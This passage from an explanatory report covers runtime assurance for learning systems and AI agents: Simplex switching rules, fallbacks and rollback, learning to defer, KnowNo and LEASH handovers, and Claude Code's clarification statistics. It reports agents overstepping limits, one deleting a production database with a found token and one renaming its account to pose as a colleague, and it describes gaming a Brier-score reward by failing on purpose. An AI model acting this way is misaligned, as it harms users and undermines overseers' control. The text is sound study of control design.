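- The advanced controller does the work. It may be too complex for anyone to verify.
- The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The decision module determines which of the two controls the system at each moment.

The baseline controller doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the advanced controller proposes actions but may carry them out only under certain conditions.

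*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is proved correct and a fast one that is not. The fast program runs in isolation, where it can rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or change any. A checker then reads through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting. The output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

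Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle, even while the normal controller is flying it.

### When to switch

The switching rule depends on the distinction in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) between admissible and recoverable states. An admissible state breaks no safety rule. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible, since it hasn't hit anything, but no longer recoverable.

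The decision module must switch to the fallback if any state the system could reach in the next interval is outside the recoverable set. Checking only that the present state is recoverable isn't enough, because the advanced controller will keep control until the next check.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at a speed v of 20 m/s. The baseline controller brakes at a deceleration a of 5 m/s², and the decision module runs at intervals T of 0.5 seconds. The car needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, so it is recoverable while the gap is at least 40 metres. Before the next check it will travel another vT = 10 metres. The advanced controller can keep control only if

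gap ≥ v²/(2a) + vT = 40 + 10 = 50 metres.

If the gap to the wall is 63, 53 and 43 metres at successive checks, the advanced controller keeps control at 53 metres because the car will still be able to stop from 43. At 43 metres the decision module switches to the fallback, which stops the car 3 metres from the wall. A monitor that checked only the present state would let the car continue at 43 metres, because it could still stop from there. The car would then start braking at 33 metres and hit the wall at about 8 m/s (30 km/h).

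The 50-metre figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the interval. If the advanced controller could accelerate at 3 m/s², the car might be travelling at 21.5 m/s by the next check, and the switching point would move out to about 57 metres. A designer can allow for this by adding a margin based on how fast the state can change. Alternatively, the decision module can simulate the advanced controller's proposed command and reject it if the resulting state would not be recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give algorithms for this second approach, which either test the resulting state against a safe region worked out in advance or simulate the baseline controller's whole rescue each time.

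This calculation doesn't use the advanced controller's confidence. The handover rule based on costs needs an estimate of the probability of success, while Simplex needs an accurate model of how the system behaves and what the baseline controller can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) stresses that the switching can only be as good as the engineers' description of the recoverable region. The monitor intervenes unnecessarily if they underestimate the region, and the rescue may fail if they overestimate it.

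Needless interventions can also lead to deaths. One pilot told researchers that a single false rescue by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To decide how late the system should act, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They measured how much time was left at that point before it would be too late to avoid the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds. A rescue that starts with less time left doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

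The guarantee also depends on the simple components. Sha lists three conditions: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple components, the simple components run on time, and they work correctly despite every fault the design allows for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the safety controller and decision module must run in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, since the extra components add cost and can themselves fail.

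### When a neural network does the seeing

Simplex already treats the advanced controller as untrusted, so a neural network that only steers poses no new problem. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that even the baseline controller can be unverified, provided that the system checks its plans at runtime. If the controller can't produce a new safe plan, the system can carry out the last one that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

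A system whose perception depends on a neural network is harder to protect. The braking rule assumes the gap to the wall is known, but a self-driving car may have to estimate it from camera images. If the estimate can be up to 8 metres too long, the designer can add a margin and switch at 58 metres, but no margin will help if the network fails to detect the wall. Some designs therefore use an uncertainty signal to check whether the perceived state can be trusted.

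SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella introduced in 2020, looks for unfamiliar images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images from normal driving. The autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy rain, poorly. SelfOracle models how large the reconstruction errors are in normal driving, and the designer picks a threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms. That rate has to be very low, because a monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm on 5% of checks will interrupt normal driving about three times a minute. In a driving simulator, SelfOracle anticipated 77% of misbehaviours, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds in advance.

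In 2021, Weiss and Tonella proposed a more general method for what they called fail-safe execution. A supervisor estimates the network's uncertainty, for example from the disagreement between several separately trained copies, and switches the system to a safe state when the uncertainty is too high. They scored a supervisor on both the accuracy of the predictions it accepts and the share it accepts, because a supervisor could achieve high accuracy by rejecting nearly everything. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, of which 90 are correct, and the supervisor rejects six of the errors and four of the correct predictions. It detects 60% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. Accuracy on the accepted predictions rises from 90% to 95.6%, but the system uses its fallback for one prediction in ten.

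Kläs and Sembach proposed uncertainty wrappers in 2019 to estimate an existing network's risk of error under conditions that affect its accuracy, such as darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree sorts test cases into groups with similar conditions, and the wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate for the group that matches current conditions. If the network got all 1,000 test cases in a group right, its error rate for that group is below about 0.46% with 99% confidence. The wrapper also estimates the chance that the system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, where the test results don't apply. The wrapper doesn't set a threshold, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate until a designer decides how much risk should trigger a fallback.

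Detection has improved since then, at least in simulation. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco reported in 2024 that disagreement between several networks caught most misbehaviours of a simulated car without any false alarms, and did better than autoencoders. The architecture has changed too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex pairing to perception, with closer cooperation between the learned and safety components than in earlier versions. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems that join software to physical processes, and found runtime monitoring among the main ways of managing uncertainty. The studies dealt with uncertainty about safety and specifications more often than uncertainty about the environment or the model. A decision module can't settle uncertainty about safety and specifications, because someone has to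 define what counts as safe.

### Calling the driver first

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, combines a handover to the driver with an automatic fallback. It covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. When such a system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. The car slows in its lane with its hazard lights on, and is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre can begin at once.

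This order works only if the automated system can keep driving safely while it waits. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The system therefore has to make a planned transition demand more than half a kilometre before the point where the car must come to a stop. When an obstacle appears suddenly, the system has no time to ask the driver, and the regulation requires it to brake or swerve by itself.

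In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving systems and sent it to the UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations. The draft also covers vehicles without a driver. In these vehicles, the automatic fallback has to be enough without a human response, because there is no driver to take over.

An AI agent could follow the same sequence, as the power-plant system did with its operator, if it continues only with recoverable work while it waits. But in most settings, an agent lacks a fallback as well understood as braking.

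### What a software agent can fall back to

The simplest fallback is to freeze, so that the agent makes no more tool calls. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a "safe-halt path" in which a diagnosis agent takes no further action, gives a short explanation, and escalates to a person. Unlike a car, an idle agent has no momentum, so freezing often leaves things as they are. Other fallbacks preserve more but need more preparation.

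| Fallback | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Prevents new tool calls | Repair half-finished changes or stop processes that are already running |
| Read-only mode | Lets the agent keep investigating without changing anything | Undo earlier changes or keep the agent from reading secrets |
| Sandbox | Confines changes to an isolated copy of the system | Protect the real system once someone releases the changes |
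| Checkpoint and rollback | Restores saved files, and sometimes running programs | Recall emails, payments or other outside effects |
| Compensation | Performs an opposite action, such as cancelling an order | Reverse an action that has no opposite |

Sandboxes come closest to the guarantee in Sha's sorting example. The agent can change a copy freely, and only changes that pass a check reach the real system. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the check. A program can confirm that a list is sorted in one pass, but no comparable test can confirm that a change to a billing system is harmless.

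The delay from these protections is usually acceptable. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) measured an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation, for a sandbox that can reverse an agent's changes. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), a file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, and a snapshot of a small virtual machine takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds. However, many agent frameworks restore files but not the memory of running programs, so after a rollback a program may still be using data that no longer exists.

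Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured how much a thorough rollback helps agents finish their work. Their system saves the agent's working context and workspace files at each decision. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it picks an earlier checkpoint and restarts from there with a note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also had the agent resume 50 failed runs from the point of failure. It recovered in 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

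Agents whose context was restored without their files succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% for agents that couldn't rewind at all. They remembered a workspace that no longer matched the real one. A fallback that restores only half of the system can therefore be worse than none. On a separate set of terminal tasks, agents that restarted from scratch after each failure succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those that continued and 83.1% for those that could rewind.

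These experiments measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether a rollback keeps a system safe. AgentRewind also relies on the agent to trigger the rollback after an outside check has rejected the agent's work, whereas in Simplex the decision module would trigger it before the damage occurred.

### Undo in everyday use

Reports from users are much less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism on real work, covering 38 coding agents and other agent systems. Only 19 reports described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 described a failure, and 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15.

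These figures aren't failure rates, because people mostly file reports when something breaks, and 98 of the 128 rest only on reports in public issue trackers. The reports still show how recovery goes wrong. One user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents in place. In both cases the mechanism worked as designed but did not restore the state the user needed.

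Logs had a better record. Of the 25 reports on them, seven described a full recovery and none described an outright failure, because a complete log let someone work out what had happened and repair it. Logs make a handover much more useful, although they can't take control from an agent.

Rollback also doesn't fix the cause of a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of the tasks were question answering, so the proportions may differ for agents that change files or manage servers. The result still suggests that a rollback should normally lead to a handover or a changed plan rather than an automatic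 retry.

### Where there is no way back

The braking rule works because a car's position and speed change gradually, so a designer can calculate how far the car could travel before the next check. In software, a single command can take a system from a normal state to an unrecoverable one, however often the monitor runs.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi defined the safety margin of a system that changes in steps as the smallest number of hazardous states it must pass through between normal operation and an accident. Their example of a hazardous state is a child-proof cap that someone has pushed down but not yet turned. At PocketOS, the margin was zero once the agent held the token, because a single call deleted the database immediately. Without improving the agent, Railway's 48-hour delay adds a hazardous state in which the deletion is pending and the owner can still cancel it.

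Switching to a fallback can't undo some effects of an agent's actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can unsend an email, and that an outside service may do things its caller can't reverse. If several agents change the same data, undoing one agent's work may also require changing the others' work. These effects have no baseline controller to switch to, so the only protection is to prevent the action.

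Prevention requires the decision module to predict what a command will do, which can be hard even when the command is short. A one-line command to run a script may do anything in the script. Prevention also requires a definition of harm. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, so designers can't list them in advance. A designer may know to forbid deleting customer data but not think to forbid renaming a colleague's account.

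Researchers who apply Simplex to AI agents are often careful about what they claim. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent check, but disclaims the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) checks changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. Its gate enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible is still probabilistic and depends on calibration. Claude Code's auto mode has the same limitation, because its classifier is itself a language model. Such designs may prevent a great deal of harm, but they rely on the checker's uncertain judgement instead of the agent's.

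### When stopping does harm

Freezing is safe only if the system can stay as it is. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some customers' records in the old system and some in the new one. If it stops after disabling a firewall for maintenance, every minute of waiting adds to the risk. Waymo's driverless cars had the same problem when they stopped and blocked streets during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

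Wang and colleagues describe a milder case. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Waiting did no further damage, but neither waiting nor rolling back the agent's own memory would restore the account name.

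Resuming an agent from a checkpoint can also do harm. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving service can detect a repeat. But an agent may word the request differently the second time, and the old key may then not match. AgentRewind avoids replaying earlier calls by restoring their results from a log, though the agent could still decide to make a similar call later.

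One way to handle these cases is to follow Auto GCAS, whose designers listed the situations in which a rescue would itself be dangerous. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling. An operator could likewise mark the steps of a task that an agent must not leave unfinished, and specify whether the fallback should complete or reverse each one. Before such a step begins, the decision module would then have to check that it can be completed or reversed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar test to vehicles, checking whether a command leaves enough of the budget to finish the mission and pass its remaining checkpoints without entering restricted areas.

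### How proponents would extend the recoverable set

The main answer to irreversible actions is compensation, which database engineers have used for decades. They divide a long operation into steps and pair each step with an opposite that makes up for it. If step four fails, the software performs the opposites of steps three, two and one. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* proposes that an agent that has rented a server and then fails a check should shut the server down. The sandbox would need an opposite for every call it permits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* would put these opposites in the access policy, so that permission to take an action comes with an instruction for reversing it.

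*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that finds a compensating operation for each of an agent's tools and uses it when a run fails. Hapuarachchi, who co-wrote that paper, found that three of 12 research systems had evaluated compensation, but none of the 38 systems in practical use offered it for the external effects of an agent's actions. Rollback is uncommon even in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

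Compensation also doesn't fully undo an action. A refund returns the money, but it doesn't help a customer who missed a rent payment in the meantime. A correction sent after a mistaken email may reach people who have already acted on the first message.

Another approach is to guarantee fewer things but prove that those guarantees hold. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. If each sees only its own spending, each can stay within the limit while their combined spending exceeds it. The paper proposes an architecture in which every change to the shared state provably preserves rules such as the budget limit. A check like this doesn't require anyone to predict every way an agent can fail, and it works even if an agent is confident and wrong, but it covers only the rules that someone has written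 down.

Engineers can already build most of a Simplex system for an agent that edits code in a sandbox, using an isolated copy, a complete snapshot, and a strict check before release. If the agent sends emails or manages live servers, they can expand the set of recoverable states with delays and compensating actions. The operator has to require approval for any remaining irreversible action at the last step from which the agent can still recover.

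## The case for teaching the agent to ask

An outside monitor sees only an agent's commands and their results. The agent also has the user's request, the files it has read and a plan for the next steps, so it is often the first component able to notice that information is missing. It can also say what is missing by asking a question such as "Does this token belong to staging or production?" and continue once someone answers, whereas a fallback can only stop the work.

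Many gaps in a task's instructions appear only after the work has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A manager who sorted the tasks into safe and unsafe ones in advance would probably have missed most of these gaps too.

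Supporters of this approach don't claim that agents already ask well. Trinh and colleagues think models have had too little training in asking, and that more would help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) recommends that developers train models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise it with people, to complement permission systems and human oversight.

### Deferring where the person does better

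Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that handing over a case whenever a model's confidence is low can make decisions worse if the person is even less reliable than the model. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but often misses the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor misses that kind even more often, the model should decide, even when it is unsure.

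Suppose half the cases are hard ones, on which the model is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. On the other half, the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 97%. A rule that hands a case to the doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 80% will send the doctor the hard cases and leave the model the easy ones. The pair is then right 75% of the time, which is worse than the model alone (80%) or the doctor alone (78.5%). Swapping the assignments raises the figure to 83.5%.

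Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. During training, the loss on each case is the loss of whoever makes the final decision, so training accounts for the person's mistakes as well as the model's. They proved that if the person does equally well on every case, the method reduces to the older one, which adds a fixed penalty for each handover. They tested it with three kinds of simulated decision-maker: an accurate one that ignored fairness, a strongly biased one, and one whose accuracy varied between groups of people. Learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both.

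Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for the case where only errors matter. The model should defer when

probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the model's best answer is right.

This is the handover rule from the first section, with the cost of the person's time, h, set to zero and the person's chance of error, q, varying by case. The method can also include a cost for consulting the person.

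To train a model to follow the rule, Mozannar and Sontag give it one extra output, "defer". Training rewards the correct answer on every past case, and also rewards "defer" on the cases the person got right. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model will follow the best possible rule if it minimises the training loss.

They also explain why training a model first and adding a confidence threshold later isn't enough. Suppose the data contain two groups, and the model can only separate the classes with a straight line. No straight line separates the classes in the larger group, but the person is always right about that group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. A model trained together with its deferral rule can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well.

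*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends this theory to a choice between several experts. It points out that some loss functions proposed for this purpose are not guaranteed to find a perfect division of labour, even when the model is capable of one.

Using learning to defer with an agent requires records of what reviewers decided and whether they were right. The second part is usually missing, because when a reviewer blocks a command, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. The reviewer's error rate also changes with workload, as in the power-plant model, so a policy trained on a quiet month may defer too often in a busy one.

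### KnowNo: asking when more than one action survives

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to set a threshold instead of retraining the model. It guarantees a success rate that the operator chooses.

In one example from the KnowNo paper, a person tells a robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

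1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. The software removes every option that scores below the threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if none of the surviving options is right.

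The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into sets of answers with a known error rate. The operator picks a tolerable failure rate ε and collects N past cases where the right action is known. The software ranks the cases by the model's score for the right action, from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε) in this ranking, with the position rounded up to a whole number.

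Suppose the operator tolerates a failure rate of 20% and has nine past cases, in which the right action scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Since (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the threshold and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.80 and the metal bowl 0.12, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold and the robot picks it without asking.

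The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones. The score of its right action is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked together, so it has an 80% chance of being in the top eight. If it is, the right action stays among the robot's options, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to a person, who picks it.

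That 80% is an average over all the sets of past cases the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set of nine could give a much lower rate. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the set they collected. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

The conformal threshold's guarantee doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, but if they don't separate right options from wrong ones well, more options survive and the robot asks for help more often. In tests based on kitchen tasks, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time with either of two language models, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E regardless of which option was right, and the robot compensated by asking for help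 in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2. If a model always gave all five options the same score, the robot would ask every time.

### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. An operator who sets a coding agent's threshold on staging tasks has no guarantee for production, where the same error message may call for a different response. A new version of the language model also changes the scores, so the operator has to repeat the calibration.

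Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average across tasks. A robot with a target success rate of 85% could fail every time on a dangerous kind of task that makes up 5% of its work and still meet the target. The method also gives all failures equal weight, whether the robot drops an apple or runs a microwave with a metal bowl inside. An operator who cares about rare deletions would have to calibrate on deletions alone, and few operators have hundreds of past deletions.

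In a task with several steps, each action changes the situation the robot faces next, so the steps aren't independent draws from one source. Ren and colleagues solve this problem by treating a whole task as one case and giving it the score of its lowest-scoring right action. A task in which the right actions scored 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75 counts as 0.60. They compute the threshold from these whole-task scores and apply it at every step. The right actions all pass the threshold exactly when the lowest-scoring one does, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

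They tested this version by having a robot arm sort three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%. Without help, it completed 38%. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler rule with the same planning success rate asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. KnowNo was clearly better, but the person still had a lot of work to do.

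The guarantee also assumes that the robot perceives the scene correctly, can carry out the chosen action, and gets correct answers from people. In the kitchen tests with PaLM 2, the robot had the right plan for 87% of the tasks but finished only 76%. Ren and colleagues left human error to later work. If people pick the wrong option one time in ten, and the robot asks for help on about two-thirds of its tasks, these errors alone could lower the success rate by almost seven percentage points.

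A coding agent could use the same method after a credential failure. Its options might be to retry, read the configuration, look for another token, or delete the volume and start again. The list is the weak point, because a command line allows far more actions than a kitchen counter. The option "not listed here" helps only if the model scores it high enough when the right action is missing.

### How long to search before asking

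KnowNo decides at each step whether to ask, but an agent can often also look for the answer itself. Two papers from 2026 work out when it should stop looking. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a junior agent learns from labelled past runs to estimate its chance of success, and it updates the estimate as it works. It passes the task to a more capable agent when continuing has a higher expected loss than handing over. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is a threshold on the estimated chance of success that changes during the run.

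*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds competition for the person's attention. In its example, a procurement manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase. A missing specification may be in the records of previous orders, or only the manager may know it, and two agents may be waiting for the manager at the same time. When an agent has finished everything else it can do, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to determine whether it should search again or ask. The right choice also depends on how busy the manager is and what the other agents need, which no single agent can see, so some of the decision has to move back to a system outside the agent.

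### Rewarding honest confidence

A model's stated confidence is more useful if training rewards the model for stating it accurately. A proper scoring rule does this by giving the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. Under the Brier score, the standard example, an agent that reports confidence r has a loss of (r − 1)² if it succeeds and r² if it fails.

Let p be the agent's true chance of success. The expected loss is

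p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's report affects only the first term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the loss is the gap between the report and the outcome, so a report of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 after a success and 0.7 after a failure. If p is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.42, but a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. Training on this rule would teach the agent to round its confidence up to 1.

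The Brier score has a loophole of its own. An agent could get a perfect score by failing every task on purpose and reporting a confidence of zero. A designer can close the loophole by adding one point for each success. The expected reward is then

p² − (r − p)²,

which is highest for an honest report and rises with the agent's chance of success. The agent now does best by trying to succeed and reporting honestly, as long as its report brings it no other benefit.

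An agent can have a good Brier score without giving a monitor a useful signal. In the first section, agent A reported 0.80 on every task, while agent B reported 0.99 on its successes and 0.95 on its failures. Agent A has the lower average loss (0.16, against 0.18 for agent B), even though its reports are the same for successes and failures. But agent B could reduce its loss to zero by reporting 1 for successes and 0 for failures, and training on the Brier score would push it in that direction. Agent A would first have to learn to tell its successes from its failures.

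Designers can also train a model directly to decide when to ask, without having it state a probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned models on examples of step-by-step reasoning that led to the decision with the lowest expected penalty. They found that telling a model the penalties for an error and for an escalation changed its behaviour only when it could reason at length before answering.

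Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question that uncovered a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of missing details it had uncovered.

After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better-aimed questions, uncovered more of the missing details and completed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This transfer is the best evidence so far that asking is a general skill, but it comes from one model and small test sets.

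The reward isn't a proper scoring rule, since the model never states a probability. It also assumes a particular value for a person's time. If we ignore the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward when 0.3p > 0.1(1 − p), where p is the chance that the question uncovers something. This means p must exceed 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold. A company whose reviewers are overloaded would need a larger penalty, which would teach the model to ask less.

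### LEASH: handing over to a stronger agent

In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026), a small, cheap model operates a computer and hands over to a large one, Claude Opus 5, when the small model seems likely to fail. No person is involved, so LEASH tests the timing of a handover without the delays and errors that people add.

The uncertainty signal comes from the small model's hidden states, the internal activations it produces while working. The researchers first run the small model on reference tasks and record its hidden states, along with whether each task or part of a task succeeded. During a new task, LEASH compares the current hidden state with the average state from the successes and the average from the failures. The closer it is to the failure average, the higher the uncertainty. The model already computes these activations when choosing its action, so the check adds almost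 no computation, and it doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence.

Two gates use this signal. The initial gate checks the task before work starts, and the runtime gate checks every action after that. They share an escalation budget, which is the share of tasks that the small model may hand over. If the total budget is p_total and the initial gate hands over a share p_start, the runtime gate may hand over this share of the remaining tasks:

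(p_total − p_start) / (1 − p_start).

With a budget of 20%, the two gates can hand over 20 out of 100 tasks. If the initial gate hands over 10, the runtime gate can hand over 10 of the remaining 90, or 11.1%. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 50% and handed over 25% at the start, so the runtime gate could hand over a third of the rest.

The runtime threshold has to account for the gate's many chances to fire during a task. If the gate fired on 1% of actions at random, it would hand over about 40% of tasks that last 50 actions. LEASH therefore takes the highest score from each reference task and sets the threshold so that the intended share of tasks exceeds it. Like KnowNo, LEASH bases its thresholds on past cases, but they target a handover rate and give no guarantee about success. The handover rate matched the target only approximately, as the four small models tested handed over between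 43% and 64% of tasks.

On 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded 37.4% of the time on its own and 73.7% with LEASH. Opus 5 alone succeeded 72.9% of the time. LEASH cost $0.41 per task, 19% less than Opus 5 alone. When the same share of tasks was handed over at random, the small model's success rate was 61.7%. Across the four small models, LEASH beat random handovers by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points.

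The comparison with Opus 5 makes LEASH look slightly better than it should, because LEASH also uses Opus 5 as a manager that divides each task into parts and checks them, while the researchers ran Opus 5 without this help. The comparison with random handovers is a better test of the signal. LEASH has a solid lead there, even though its runtime scores were only slightly better than chance at separating parts of a task that succeeded from parts that failed. A weak signal can be worth using when whoever takes over is available immediately and usually does better than the agent.

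The initial gate may not be worth having. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 71.7% of tasks with the runtime gate alone and 67.9% with both gates. The rise to 73.7% came from another feature, in which the small model keeps running after the handover. At every third step, it works out what it would do in the large model's place, and LEASH scores the resulting hidden state. If the score is high, LEASH discards the large model's pending action and prompts it to reconsider. This happened in 31 tasks, and the success rate on those tasks was 64.5%, compared with 48.4% without the feature. Wang and colleagues caution that they haven't isolated the effect of these interventions.

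A stronger agent can supply skill, but not authority or knowledge of what the user wants. LEASH also scores the chance that the small model will fail, not how much the handover would help, so it can hand over tasks that both models would fail, which uses more compute without any benefit.

### How often Claude Code asks

The largest dataset on agents that ask people questions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

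Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct a mistake or add technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
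| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Missing credentials account for about one stop in eight, so agents do often ask in the situation that went wrong at PocketOS. The data can't show how often they improvised instead. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to provide facts or corrections it didn't have, which suggests that it left some questions unasked.

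Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns against overinterpreting this. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude drafts a plan before changing anything, may also affect how often it asks. The data cover one company's product, used mostly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude itself rated the complexity of the tasks, and the researchers couldn't check the conversations by hand because of privacy rules. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so even an agent that stopped at random would ask more often on them.

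### Whether agents ask at the right moment

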